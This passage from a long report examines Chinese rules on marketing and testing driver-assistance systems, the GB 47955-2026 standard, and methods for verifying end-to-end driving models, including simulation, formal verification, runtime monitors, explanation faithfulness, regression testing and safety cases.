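The ban on "take over" makes sense because a driver using a Level 2 system is responsible for the driving throughout, so the phrase belongs to Level 3. Carmakers had been obscuring the difference between the two levels with labels such as "L2.9" and "L2.99999", which have no technical meaning.

The leaked version also seems stricter about updates than the written rules. Reuters' transcript requires companies to wait for approval, while the February annex requires them only to file each update with both MIIT and SAMR. Analysts told Reuters that the stricter rules would raise costs and slow development. The rules could also delay safety fixes, but they would make it harder for companies to use their customers as testers.

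Even China's filing rule requires information that California's routine reports lack. Each update must have a unique identifier, and the company must record which systems the update changes and assess the effects. Inspectors must also be able to read the software version from the car through a standard port.

Companies changed their language within days. Li reports that Horizon Robotics, which supplies driving systems to more than 40 car brands, dropped the term "smart driving" at a launch on April 18 and referred instead to "Level 2 driving-assist solutions". Sixth Tone reports that several exhibitors at the Shanghai motor show that month told Chinese media they had rushed to revise their displays.

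Rival executives had already criticised this kind of marketing. Wei Jianjun, the chairman of Great Wall Motors, warned that "smart driving is not a show". Lu Fang, who runs Dongfeng's premium brand Voyah, blamed internet companies that had started making cars and called their promotion "incredibly irresponsible". Both men work for established carmakers that compete with those newcomers, but their complaint about the labels was accurate.

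Banning words does little to stop companies from publishing misleading numbers. The day before the MIIT meeting, the Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, a group of car brands that use Huawei's driving system, called for the "standardized" use of smart driving. In the same notice, it claimed that the system had helped 700,000 vehicles avoid 1.7 million possible accidents, or about 2.4 per car. At the US rate of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would take about 60 years to have that many crashes. China's crash rate would have to be many times higher for the system to have prevented that many ordinary crashes. Most were presumably situations a driver would have handled without help, or bumps too small to report. The claim uses none of the banned words, so a regulator would have to show that the number itself was misleading.

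### What would prove exaggeration

SAMR and MIIT proposed rules on the marketing of driver assistance in August 2025. *China drafts rules to curb exaggerated marketing of assisted driving features* (Cheng, 2025) reports that their draft notice repeats the ban on misleading names and adds a ban on marketing that encourages unsafe speeds. SAMR would also ask the technical bodies that handle recalls to assess cases of "excessive publicity". Engineers who investigate defects would then judge what a car can do, which is a better basis for a ruling than the wording of an advertisement alone.

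But the draft doesn't say how they should decide. Suppose a company advertises that its car handles roadworks, and the car does so in nine tests out of ten. One side could call the advertisement true while the other calls it dangerous. To settle the dispute, the regulator would need to specify the roadworks, the speed, the number of runs and the failure rate it would tolerate.

The draft would also require companies to report collisions that happen while driver assistance is in use, and the regulators would publicly name those that failed to. Companies couldn't release updates they hadn't filed or fully tested, or use updates to hide defects. Those that updated their software often would face extra inspections, which could discourage carelessness but could also discourage companies from fixing problems quickly.

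The consultation closed on September 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* page lists it as still being processed. Regulators can already act under general advertising law. According to Sixth Tone, the Ministry of Public Security warned in April 2025 that companies could be fined five to ten times what they spent on misleading advertisements. It is less clear how such a fine would apply to an executive's social media post, such as the one on Weibo in which Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's car business, wrote that his car "drove itself all the way" on a long holiday trip.

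Enforcement widened in 2026. In August, MIIT, SAMR and two other ministries announced a one-year inspection campaign covering testing institutions as well as carmakers, according to CCTV's *Four Departments Launch Special Campaign to Improve Production Conformity and Quality* (2026). Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that inspectors are to check whether marketing matches a product's capabilities, whether companies have tested their driver assistance adequately, and whether they keep complete logs for investigations.

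In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that gives buyers a remedy when a company misrepresents a car's automation level or performance. Courts can also order manufacturers to hand over true and complete driving data when they need it to determine the cause of a crash. In a case like the SU7's, the families' lawyers could then look beyond the company's summary, though the data would still come from the company. Private lawsuits can also proceed without waiting for a regulator, which matters because a regulator's case over a product's name can take as long as California's did over Autopilot.

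### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

In July 2025, three months after the MIIT meeting, some of these systems failed publicly in a test where no car got a perfect score. Dongchedi, a car site owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance, worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to stage common accidents on real roads, including a closed highway. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the organisers ran 36 vehicles through 15 scenarios on highways and city streets, using mannequins, mock vehicles and other traffic.

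Accounts of the test disagree on basic numbers. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports 40 vehicles, while Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, gives 36 models from more than 20 brands. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives "216 crashes", but this is probably the number of possible highway runs, since 36 cars each running six scenarios once would make 216. ChinaEVHome reports only 183 highway tests, about five per car, so there can't have been 216 highway crashes.

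Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best in the highway tests, each passing five of the six scenarios, according to Pakistan Today's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test*. BYD's Denza Z9GT and the Huawei-backed Aito M9 each failed three. Tesla also did best in the city tests, but had problems there, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

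Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reposted the highway video and said that Tesla had achieved these results without access to local training data. Huawei's alliance acknowledged the test but declined to comment on it, according to iChongqing. The day after publication, Dongchedi defended itself against a backlash, saying that people were misusing its videos to spread false claims and that no car had passed everything.

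The failures are better evidence than the ranking. A single run in which a car hits a mannequin in a realistic scenario is enough to show a weakness that its driver needs to know about, but ranking the cars takes many more runs. If all 36 cars were equally good and each had a 50% chance of passing any highway scenario, about four of them would still pass at least five out of six by luck. The chance that two particular cars would both do so is only about 1%, so the two Tesla results suggest that Tesla was better than average in these scenarios. But the gap between five passes and three is too small to show that any one car is better than another. Repeating each scenario ten times, with the same speeds and distances, would be a much stronger test.

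The choice of scenarios matters as much. Dongchedi chose typical accidents, which makes sense for a safety test, but six different scenarios could have produced a different ranking. The results also don't account for how often each situation occurs. A car that fails in a rare situation may have fewer crashes overall than one that fails in a common one. The February annex encourages companies to build a shared library of dangerous scenarios, and companies that ranked poorly would find it harder to dismiss the results if they had accepted the scenarios in advance.

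Dongchedi also had an incentive to show crashes, which attract more viewers than uneventful stops. Li had written that April about creators who post sensational driving clips for views and advertising income, and about traditional outlets tempted to do the same. This incentive is a reason to want the full protocol and every run published, but the collisions still happened. Staged tests can also show what the car does when no driver steps in, which Tesla's crash statistics can't.

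The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, a state-linked laboratory, followed with a larger programme. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports that the institute tested more than 40 models in over 20 highway situations and more than 30 city ones, and concluded that the technology had improved significantly overall. Forty models in 50 situations make 2,000 combinations, so the "thousands of tests" in the report could mean only one or two runs of each.

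### The mandatory standard

MIIT began work on an official test in 2024, before the SU7 crash. The ministry announced the result, GB 47955-2026, on July 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers systems that keep a car in one lane, systems that also change lanes when the driver asks, and navigation-assisted driving. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes checking these systems through track tests, road tests and a review of the company's documents.

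The companies that dispute each other's marketing helped to write the standard. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists a Huawei affiliate, Xiaomi, BYD, XPENG and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary among the drafters. In one round of consultation in 2025, 64 organisations sent 1,764 comments. It is harder for a company to reject a test it agreed to than one designed by a car website. But these companies also had an interest in setting requirements their own cars could meet.

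The details here come from the September 2025 draft, and some may have changed in the final text. The research firm 興業研究 counted 46 track-test items in the draft. For most of them, the tester sets the highest speed the system allows, so a highway system limited to 120 km/h is tested at 120. One test puts roadworks in the car's path, as in the SU7 crash. The system must be on and can brake or change lanes, but it fails if the car hits anything. In one other obstacle test, the system can still pass after a collision if the car has slowed to "a safe level".

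The drafting notes add that the car still passes if its separate emergency braking system prevents the collision. That is reasonable for a buyer, who gets the whole car, but a pass doesn't show whether the learned driving model recognised the hazard, just as Waymo's crash record doesn't show how often its checker intervenes.

The draft requires only one run of each test, so a car that would hit the roadworks one time in five has an 80% chance of passing that test. Passing all 46 tests is harder. If a car had the same chance of failing each one, passing them all would rule out a failure rate above about 6%, with 95% confidence. That is enough to catch a poor system, but a 6% failure rate at roadworks would still be alarming.

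The road test lasts 72 hours for each type of road on which the system works, so a system that works on both highways and city streets needs 144 hours. At an average of 100 km/h, 72 hours of highway driving covers about 4,500 miles, which is even less useful for measuring a crash rate than California's 50,000-mile stages. The test's purpose is to expose obvious faults, such as stopping for no reason or ignoring traffic lights.

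Some of these faults are open to argument. The draft distinguishes things a system must do from things it must aim to do, such as avoiding unnecessary emergency braking. If a car misses one of those aims because of outside circumstances, the testing body consults the manufacturer's documents before deciding whether it has failed, so the company's own explanation becomes part of the evidence.

Those documents resemble a safety case. The manufacturer must submit summaries of its hazard analysis, criteria for acceptable risk and test results, and keep the full versions available for inspection. The manufacturer itself declares that the documents match the product. The testing body can check samples, and it introduces faults while the system is running to see whether the car responds as documented.

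### Drivers, recorders and updates

Much of the standard is about the driver. MIIT wanted to curb "zero takeover" marketing, according to BCCCI's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*. Under the 2025 draft, a system can't switch on until it has confirmed that the driver has completed training and read the instructions. This could correct a misleading advertisement more directly than banning a word would, provided drivers don't just tap through the training.

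While the system is on, it must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver who looks away gets a prompt within five seconds, a stronger one within another three, and a warning to take control within five more. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within another ten seconds. Repeated lapses lock the driver out of the system for at least 30 minutes, as Newsgd reports. These limits are strict compared with drivers' habits, but a car travelling at 116 km/h covers about 160 metres in the five seconds before the first prompt, more than twice the distance the SU7 would have had left two seconds before impact.

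Under the draft, the system also cannot switch on unless its data recorder is ready. The recorder covers the change from on to off, which was the critical moment in the SU7 crash. Investigators could use that record, instead of a company's announcement, to establish when the system warned the driver and when it stopped steering. Under the standard, these data would be retrievable after a crash, but not necessarily public.

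Drivers may have to wait for some of these protections. The April 2026 draft gave newly approved models 13 months after the effective date to meet every requirement, and already approved models 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard for Safety Requirements*. If the final text kept that schedule, the deadlines are February 2028 and February 2029. In the 2025 version, companies could postpone data recording the longest, according to SESEC, a European standards office in China.

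For updates, the draft refers to a separate mandatory standard on vehicle software, and the February 2025 filing rules also apply. The draft also includes rules for deciding when a modified vehicle still counts as the type that passed. If those rules let a carmaker retrain the whole network without new tests, as California's rules generally do, the 46 passes will come from a model that the car no longer uses.

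### From banned words to minimum performance

The standard gives regulators a better way to deal with some claims. If a company says its car can handle roadworks, there is now an official test, and a car that fails it can't get approval. But a company whose car passes can still exaggerate by advertising a successful run without mentioning the speed. In December 2025, a CCTV report showed a car changing lanes around roadworks at 90 km/h in a trial connected with the new standard, and quoted an expert who credited technologies such as end-to-end models. The SU7 was going 116 km/h, at which a car needs about two-thirds more distance to brake to a stop than at 90 km/h.

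Passing also can't support a claim that a car is better than others, because every approved system will have passed. It can't support claims about prevented accidents either, such as the Huawei alliance's figure of 1.7 million. Checking that figure would require a definition of a prevented accident, plus crash counts and mileage with the system on and off. The August 2025 draft notice asks companies to report crashes but not mileage, so even if it became final, Chinese regulators, like NHTSA, would lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

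The standard's track tests treat a learned model much like any other car system. In November 2026, China's automotive standards committee published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on developing end-to-end models and another on testing driving systems that use them. The guides would be voluntary, and the committee is taking comments until December 10.

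## What can be verified about an end-to-end model before release and after each update?

Developers can't wait for millions of miles of crash data before deciding whether to release a retrained end-to-end driving model. Several methods give results sooner, but each verifies a narrower claim than "this model drives safely".

| Method | What it needs | What a good result shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
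| Replay | Recordings of human driving | The model plans roughly what the driver did | The model's errors never affect what it sees next |
| Closed-loop simulation | A simulated world that responds to the model | The model copes with the results of its own steering | The simulation differs from the road |
| Scenario tests | A list of situations | The model handles those situations | Failures lie between the tested situations |
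| Formal verification | The network's weights and a defined set of images | The output stays within a limit for every image in the set | The set leaves out real conditions |
| Runtime monitor | A planned path and a map of the surroundings | The path is clear on that map | The map is wrong |
| Explanations | The model's own text | The text matches the path | The text had little influence on the path |
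| Regression tests | Two versions and the same scenarios | Known abilities survived the update | The update broke something nobody tested |

### Replaying a recorded drive

Replay, or open-loop testing, is the cheapest method. Engineers feed the model camera frames from a human's drive and measure how far its planned path is from the human's. The images are real and nobody has to build a simulator. But the next frame always comes from the human's drive, whatever the model planned. Suppose a model drifts 10 cm to the right every second. In replay it starts each second back where the human was, so its error never exceeds 10 cm. In a real car the errors would add up, and after seven seconds the car would be 70 cm off centre and crossing the lane line.

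In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), this kind of distance error had almost no correlation with scores in a closed-loop simulator. More elaborate replay scores have a similar problem. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, checks whether a planned path would have hit anything or left the road, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop because the model plans only once and nothing reacts. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists a NAVSIM score of 83.4 for the research model UniAD, which succeeded in only 16% of the closed-loop tests in another benchmark, Bench2Drive. A second model, Hydra-MDP, scored only three points higher on NAVSIM but succeeded in 30% of the Bench2Drive tests. Some of the mismatch may arise because NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses computer-generated ones.

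*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) improved replay scores by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain, which raised the scores' correlation with closed-loop results in the CARLA simulator by 13%. This makes replay more useful for discarding bad versions early, but closed-loop simulation is still only a substitute for road testing.

### From the simulator to the road

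In a closed-loop simulation, the model's steering moves a simulated car, and the simulator generates what the cameras would see from the new position. CARLA draws its scenes like a video game. AlpaSim, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, can instead use reconstructions of real drives. *Argus* (2026) notes that the reconstructions are faithful only near the recorded path, so AlpaSim's 2026 challenge keeps the car within 4 metres of it. The scenes last at most about 20 seconds, and other road users repeat what they did in the recording, so the car behind won't react if the model brakes earlier than the original driver did.

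A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures, and one that is unrealistic in other ways can produce failures that would never happen on a road. *Cam2Sim* (2026) found such false failures when it compared the same driving system on a real route, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with reconstructed images. The system failed every run in the standard simulator and completed every run in the reconstruction. An engineer with only the standard simulator would have blamed the driving system for the simulator's flaws.

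*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the mismatch between simulation and reality. About three-quarters proposed ways to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Realistic images are therefore weak evidence that a model that passes in the simulator will also pass on the road.

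Companies rely on simulation for situations their cars rarely meet. Waymo (2026) generates rare scenes with its Waymo World Model and says this creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies found that test results from its GAIA-3 simulator closely mirror those from real driving. Checking Wayve's claim would require scores for the same software in the same situations, both simulated and real.

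Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, developed a way to use such pairs. They run some scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and many more only in simulation. They then calculate

estimate = road average + β × (simulator average over the extra scenarios − simulator average over the paired scenarios)

where β depends on how well the simulator predicts the road results. Suppose a car keeps an average clearance of 1.5 metres in its road tests. The simulator gives 1.7 metres for the same scenarios and 1.6 for 100,000 others. If β is 1, the estimate is 1.4 metres. The simulator is too optimistic by 20 cm, but that error cancels out. What remains is the information that the road tests happened to be slightly easier than average.

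The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real scores. With far more simulated runs than real ones, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from road tests alone. Adding the simulations to 1,000 road tests therefore gives the precision of about 5,300 road tests if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 1,300 if it is 0.5. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried the method on a driving dataset, a real automated car and a four-legged robot, and it reduced the uncertainty in all three.

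The method can also use results from an older version of the software in place of the simulator's, which is a more careful way to reuse old evidence than pooling miles. But it estimates average performance, and Luo and colleagues stress that rare extremes and known failures need separate tests. A company whose road tests include no crashes has none to check its simulator's crash predictions against.

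### Proving what happens between the tests

A scenario test fixes a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out 20 metres ahead at night, and checks whether the car gets through it. Varying six features of a situation across ten settings each gives a million combinations, which would take 231 days of simulator time at 20 seconds per run. Even then, a car that passes in clear air and in thick fog might fail in light fog.

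Formal verification can cover such gaps. It uses a network's weights to calculate a limit that the output can't exceed for any image in a defined set, including images nobody has run. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to small networks that steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 mph. They took two images from the same spot in CARLA, one clear and one foggy, and blended them. At a strength of s = 0 the image is clear, at s = 1 it has the full fog, and at s = 0.4 it is 60% clear and 40% foggy. The property they checked was

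for every s from 0 to 1, |steering at strength s − steering in clear air| ≤ 0.84°

with the difference averaged over points along the route, so that brief errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The 0.84° comes from the width of the lane. A car 2.16 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 67 cm to spare on each side. A steering error Δδ held for T seconds moves a car sideways by about v²T²Δδ ÷ 2L, where v is its speed, L is the distance between its axles and Δδ is in radians. At 20 mph, an error of 0.84° moves the car 67 cm in 1.85 seconds, the time Ghalan and colleagues chose after seeing when cars began to leave the lane. By the same formula, the limit at 60 mph would be only about 0.09°.

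The calculation pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Take a toy network that computes 2s − 1 and 1 − 2s, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the two. If s can be anything from 0 to 1, so can each result, and adding their maximums gives a limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two results are never positive together. Calculating the limit separately for each half of the range of s gives exactly 1. Ghalan and colleagues used a sharper method called CROWN and split the range into 16 pieces. The calculated limit can be too high but never too low, so a network that passes is within the tolerance for the whole set. A network that doesn't pass may be unsafe or just hard to analyse.

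Researchers trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road. They trained one network in each pair only on clear weather and the other also on fog, night and low sun. They then compared the verification results with three simulated laps in each condition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | In lane, verified | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified |
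| Highway, mixed training | In lane, verified | In lane, verified | In lane, verified |
| Arterial, clear training | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified | Left lane, not verified |
| Arterial, mixed training | In lane, not verified | In lane, not verified | In lane, verified |

No verified network left its lane, but the mixed-training network came very close, drifting its entire allowance of 67 cm in low sun on the arterial road. The property limits only how much the steering changes from clear weather, so it doesn't cover errors the network already makes in clear weather.

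In the two cases where the network stayed in its lane but failed verification, the calculation allowed the fog or darkness to vary from point to point. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns that pushed the average steering error about 20% over the tolerance. CARLA's fog is uniform, so a lap can't contain such a pattern, but real fog is patchy. The arterial calculation covers 133 points. Trying just ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ laps, while the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

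The clear-training network's results on the arterial road are the best evidence for checking intermediate strengths of fog and sun. At full strength, fog changed its steering by 69% of the tolerance and low sun by 37%, so a check of only full-strength images would have passed it. The largest changes were 101% of the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 187% at a low-sun strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues say that these changes explain why the car left its lane on every lap, but the laps used full-strength fog and sun, where the calculated change was within the tolerance. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the unfamiliar views the car saw once it began to drift. They have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths, so the study doesn't show that it would fail in moderate fog.

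### Why "drives safely" is hard to prove

These networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 units that replace negative numbers with zero. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters. Each unit that might be either zero or positive loosens the calculated limit, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. An exact method avoids this by considering both possibilities for every such unit, but 50 of them already give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

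Defining the set of images to verify is harder than handling the size of the network. If every pixel can change independently by enough to turn day into night, the set also includes countless images that no camera could produce. Blending two images avoids this, but a 40% blend may not match what a camera records in moderate fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical fog model that resembled CARLA's fog fairly well, but dropped it because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's fog. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with random variation that two images can't capture.

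Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to write down the property to be verified. "Never steer into a pedestrian" requires a definition of every possible image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody can write one, which is why engineers use learned perception. Whether a path is safe also depends on what other people do next. A car that never moves satisfies "never drive into anything", so the property would also need to specify how much progress the car should make and what risk is acceptable in return.

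### Checking each path before the car follows it

A runtime monitor's task is easier because it only has to check the path the model has just proposed. Waymo's onboard validation layer does this. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh et al., 2026) presents a research version and measures how well it works.

Yu and colleagues' system uses the front camera to predict two maps, one of where the car can drive and one of where other vehicles will be. A fixed program simulates the car following the driving model's planned path and places the car's four corners and centre on both maps at each moment. It raises an alarm if any of these points leaves the drivable area or touches a vehicle, or comes within 40 cm of doing either. The driving model then generates a second path, and the program picks the safer one. The program needs no training because its rule is simple geometry. Yu and colleagues also trained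 a network on 66,385 labelled examples to make the same judgement from the same maps, and it did no better than the fixed program.

On a set of difficult scenes, the program, given correct maps, detected 63% of the paths that left the drivable area and 79% of those that led to a collision under NAVSIM's rules. More than 90% of its detections were correct. It misses some violations because it checks only five points on a coarse grid. It also has no rule for traffic lights or lane direction, and its second map shows only vehicles, so a pedestrian wouldn't appear on it.

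In a car, the monitor's maps come from a perception system that can fail just as the planner's can. Yu and colleagues trace most of the monitor's errors to these predicted maps. The predicted clearance to the edge of the drivable area was off by 50 cm on average, more than the 40 cm alarm threshold. Without the monitor, the driving model failed at least one of NAVSIM's hard safety checks in 1,060 of 12,146 scenes. The monitor fixed a serious failure in 53 scenes and introduced one in 9, so most failures remained. NAVSIM replays recordings, so these are counts of unsafe plans, not crashes.

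A monitor is most useful if it fails at different times from the planner. As an invented example, suppose a planner misses one cyclist in 10,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss one cyclist in a million. If the monitor fails in half the cases where the planner fails, because glare has blinded the camera they share, together they miss one in 20,000. This is a good reason to give the monitor a different sensor, such as lidar.

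Training can also make the monitor less independent. Yu and colleagues used the same monitor during training to teach the model to prefer safer paths. This improved its driving score about three times as much as monitoring alone had, and adding the monitor afterwards gave no measurable improvement. The training is worth doing, but when a model has been trained to satisfy a monitor, the mistakes it still makes will tend to be ones the monitor can't detect.

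### Does the model's explanation show how it decided?

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", before they produce a path. This appears to be the readable record that other end-to-end models lack. If the text guides the car, changing its meaning should change the path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much four models' explanations affect their driving paths. The researchers edited each model's explanation, for example by swapping left and right, fed it back and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, then compared the remainder with the movement caused by blanking out the cameras.

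For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did. Changing the text's meaning moved it only about 3% as much. These models needed some text to drive normally, but its meaning hardly mattered. Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak overall, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2 metres, more than half the width of a lane. In another test, VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning also influenced its actions, while ORION's did not.

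An influential explanation can still be wrong. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in 187 of 202. The measure may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its explanation, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

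In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged paths relative to the lane to allow for bends. They checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand and rejected 50, mostly for describing things the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. The model's path didn't follow 26 of the 100 sound explanations. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch between text and path is therefore a useful warning sign, although the automatic detectors they built also raised many false alarms.

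A match is much weaker evidence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided, and training can produce the first without the second. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was causing a car's behaviour and what would change it. The best answered 71% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better at predicting how the car's path should change. An outsider should give little weight to the plain-language explanations from Tesla's network until Tesla shows that changing the reasons changes the driving.

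### When an update makes one thing worse

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the usual shortcut, rerunning only the tests that involve the changed code, assumes that changes have local effects, which they don't in autonomous systems. All the old tests therefore need to be rerun after a model is retrained.

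Suppose a company runs versions A and B of its model through the same 10,000 simulated scenarios. (The numbers are invented.)

| Scenario | Runs | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 6,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Crossing a junction | 3,000 | 90 | 60 |
| Passing roadworks | 900 | 45 | 36 |
| Cyclist pulling out around a parked van | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 197 | 136 |

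Version B has 31% fewer failures overall but hits or endangers the cyclist five times as often. This barely affects the overall figure because cyclists appear in only 1% of the runs. If they appeared in 20%, B would have about 50% more failures than A. Which version looks better therefore depends on the scenarios the company chooses. A total also counts a clipped traffic cone the same as an injured cyclist.

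The cyclist result might be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, B would do this much worse about 2% of the time. A company that tests 50 kinds of scenario should therefore expect a gap like this in about one of them. The company should rerun the cyclist scenario perhaps 1,000 times with each version before deciding. It should also count how many individual scenarios changed result. B might have fixed 61 failures and introduced none, or fixed 150 and introduced 89, and the total would be 136 either way.

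Real changes produce mixed results like these. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a new way to choose among a model's candidate paths. With it, Alpamayo 1.5 scored higher on average in AlpaSim and left the road less often, but collided slightly more often. *FlashDrive* (2026) made a driving model respond faster and kept its overall driving quality, but the model's wrong-lane score worsened from 0.45 to 0.51. *FlashDrive* attributes this to brief changes of heading near junctions and merges, and concludes that the speed-up doesn't compromise safety. That may be right, but the test's 100 clips are too few to rule out a rise in rare crashes.

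Thorough retesting is slow. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) studied a driver-assistance system with 224 tests that together take 59 hours to simulate. Five updates to its cruise control and lane keeping could produce 11 new combinations, and running every test on each combination would take 27 days. The study proposes first running the tests most likely to reveal a failure, which finds problems sooner but can't show that the remaining tests would pass.

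Engineers can also generate new test scenarios. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) works out the cause of a failure and generates variations that should trigger the same fault, so engineers can check whether an update has fixed it. The variations are useful because a learned model may have memorised the original scenario if engineers added it to the training data. To look for new faults, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for scenarios in which two versions behave most differently. This can uncover regressions nobody thought to test for, but it can't find faults that both versions share.

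### A safety case with gaps in it

A safety case should bring such results together in one argument. Yu and colleagues built theirs for SimLingo, the research model that takes instructions in ordinary language, using a method they call RAISE. Analysts first list the functions the system should perform and the situations it will meet. For SimLingo, there were five functions, such as processing camera images properly, and nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. The analysts then work out how each function could fail and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They also list instructions that the car should obey, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out.

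The analysts then fill in two reusable templates, one for the argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the argument that it carries out safe ones. Each template splits its goal into smaller ones by situation. For each of the lowest-level goals, RAISE searches the system's documents for a "suitable" piece of evidence. This step is the weakest because RAISE sets no standard for what is suitable.

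| Step | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | The analysts' judgement | Evidence that the list is complete; ambiguous and hostile instructions are left for later work |
| Label instructions safe or dangerous | The situation in which someone gives them | Evidence that the model recognises that situation |
| Split the top goal into smaller ones | The two templates | Proof that meeting every smaller goal makes the car safe |
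| Support each smallest goal | Existing documents and simulator results | A required number of tests, a maximum failure rate and road data |
| Keep the case up to date | Planned work on tracing changes | A rule for what to test again after retraining |

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. For example, engineers could test whether SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions at junctions by giving it 300 different ones in closed-loop simulator tests. If it rejected them all, they could be 95% confident that it obeys fewer than 1% of such instructions, provided the 300 were a fair sample of the dangerous instructions passengers give at junctions. They would still need road tests to show that the simulator's junctions are realistic enough, and would have to repeat the 300 tests every time they retrained the model.

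## What evidence would let outsiders check a company's claim?

A safety case lets outsiders check a company's reasoning only if they can read the case and test its evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for a safety case among three roles. A builder, normally the developer, puts together the claims, arguments and evidence. A validator, such as a government body or an accredited third party, checks that the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A registry keeps every validated version so others can compare systems and trace changes. Existing rules for automated driving always provide for a builder, usually for a validator of some kind, and almost never for a registry that the public can use.

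### What the standards require

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must cover, but it sets no pass marks, so each company chooses and defends its own targets. An independent assessor must review the case, though the assessor can be an employee of the same company who works separately from the developers.

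Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the engineering process. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but its software mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. Engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then redesign the system to handle the known hazards and test to find unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this to AI components, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. A company that follows both has a sensible process, but an outsider can't tell from that how often its cars crash.

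In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving systems. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the US, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK supported it. Under the UN approach, a manufacturer presents a safety case and its system for managing safety, an authority audits and tests them, and the manufacturer reports on how the cars perform in use. The regulation won't bind anyone in the US unless NHTSA writes its own version, a process Covington expects to be slow and uncertain.

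Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest towards public checking. Its safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. The government must monitor authorised cars and publish annual reports. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and it can be a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information. The government planned to have the full system running in late 2027, so it's too early to know how detailed the reports will be.

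| Rules | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | What the public sees | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
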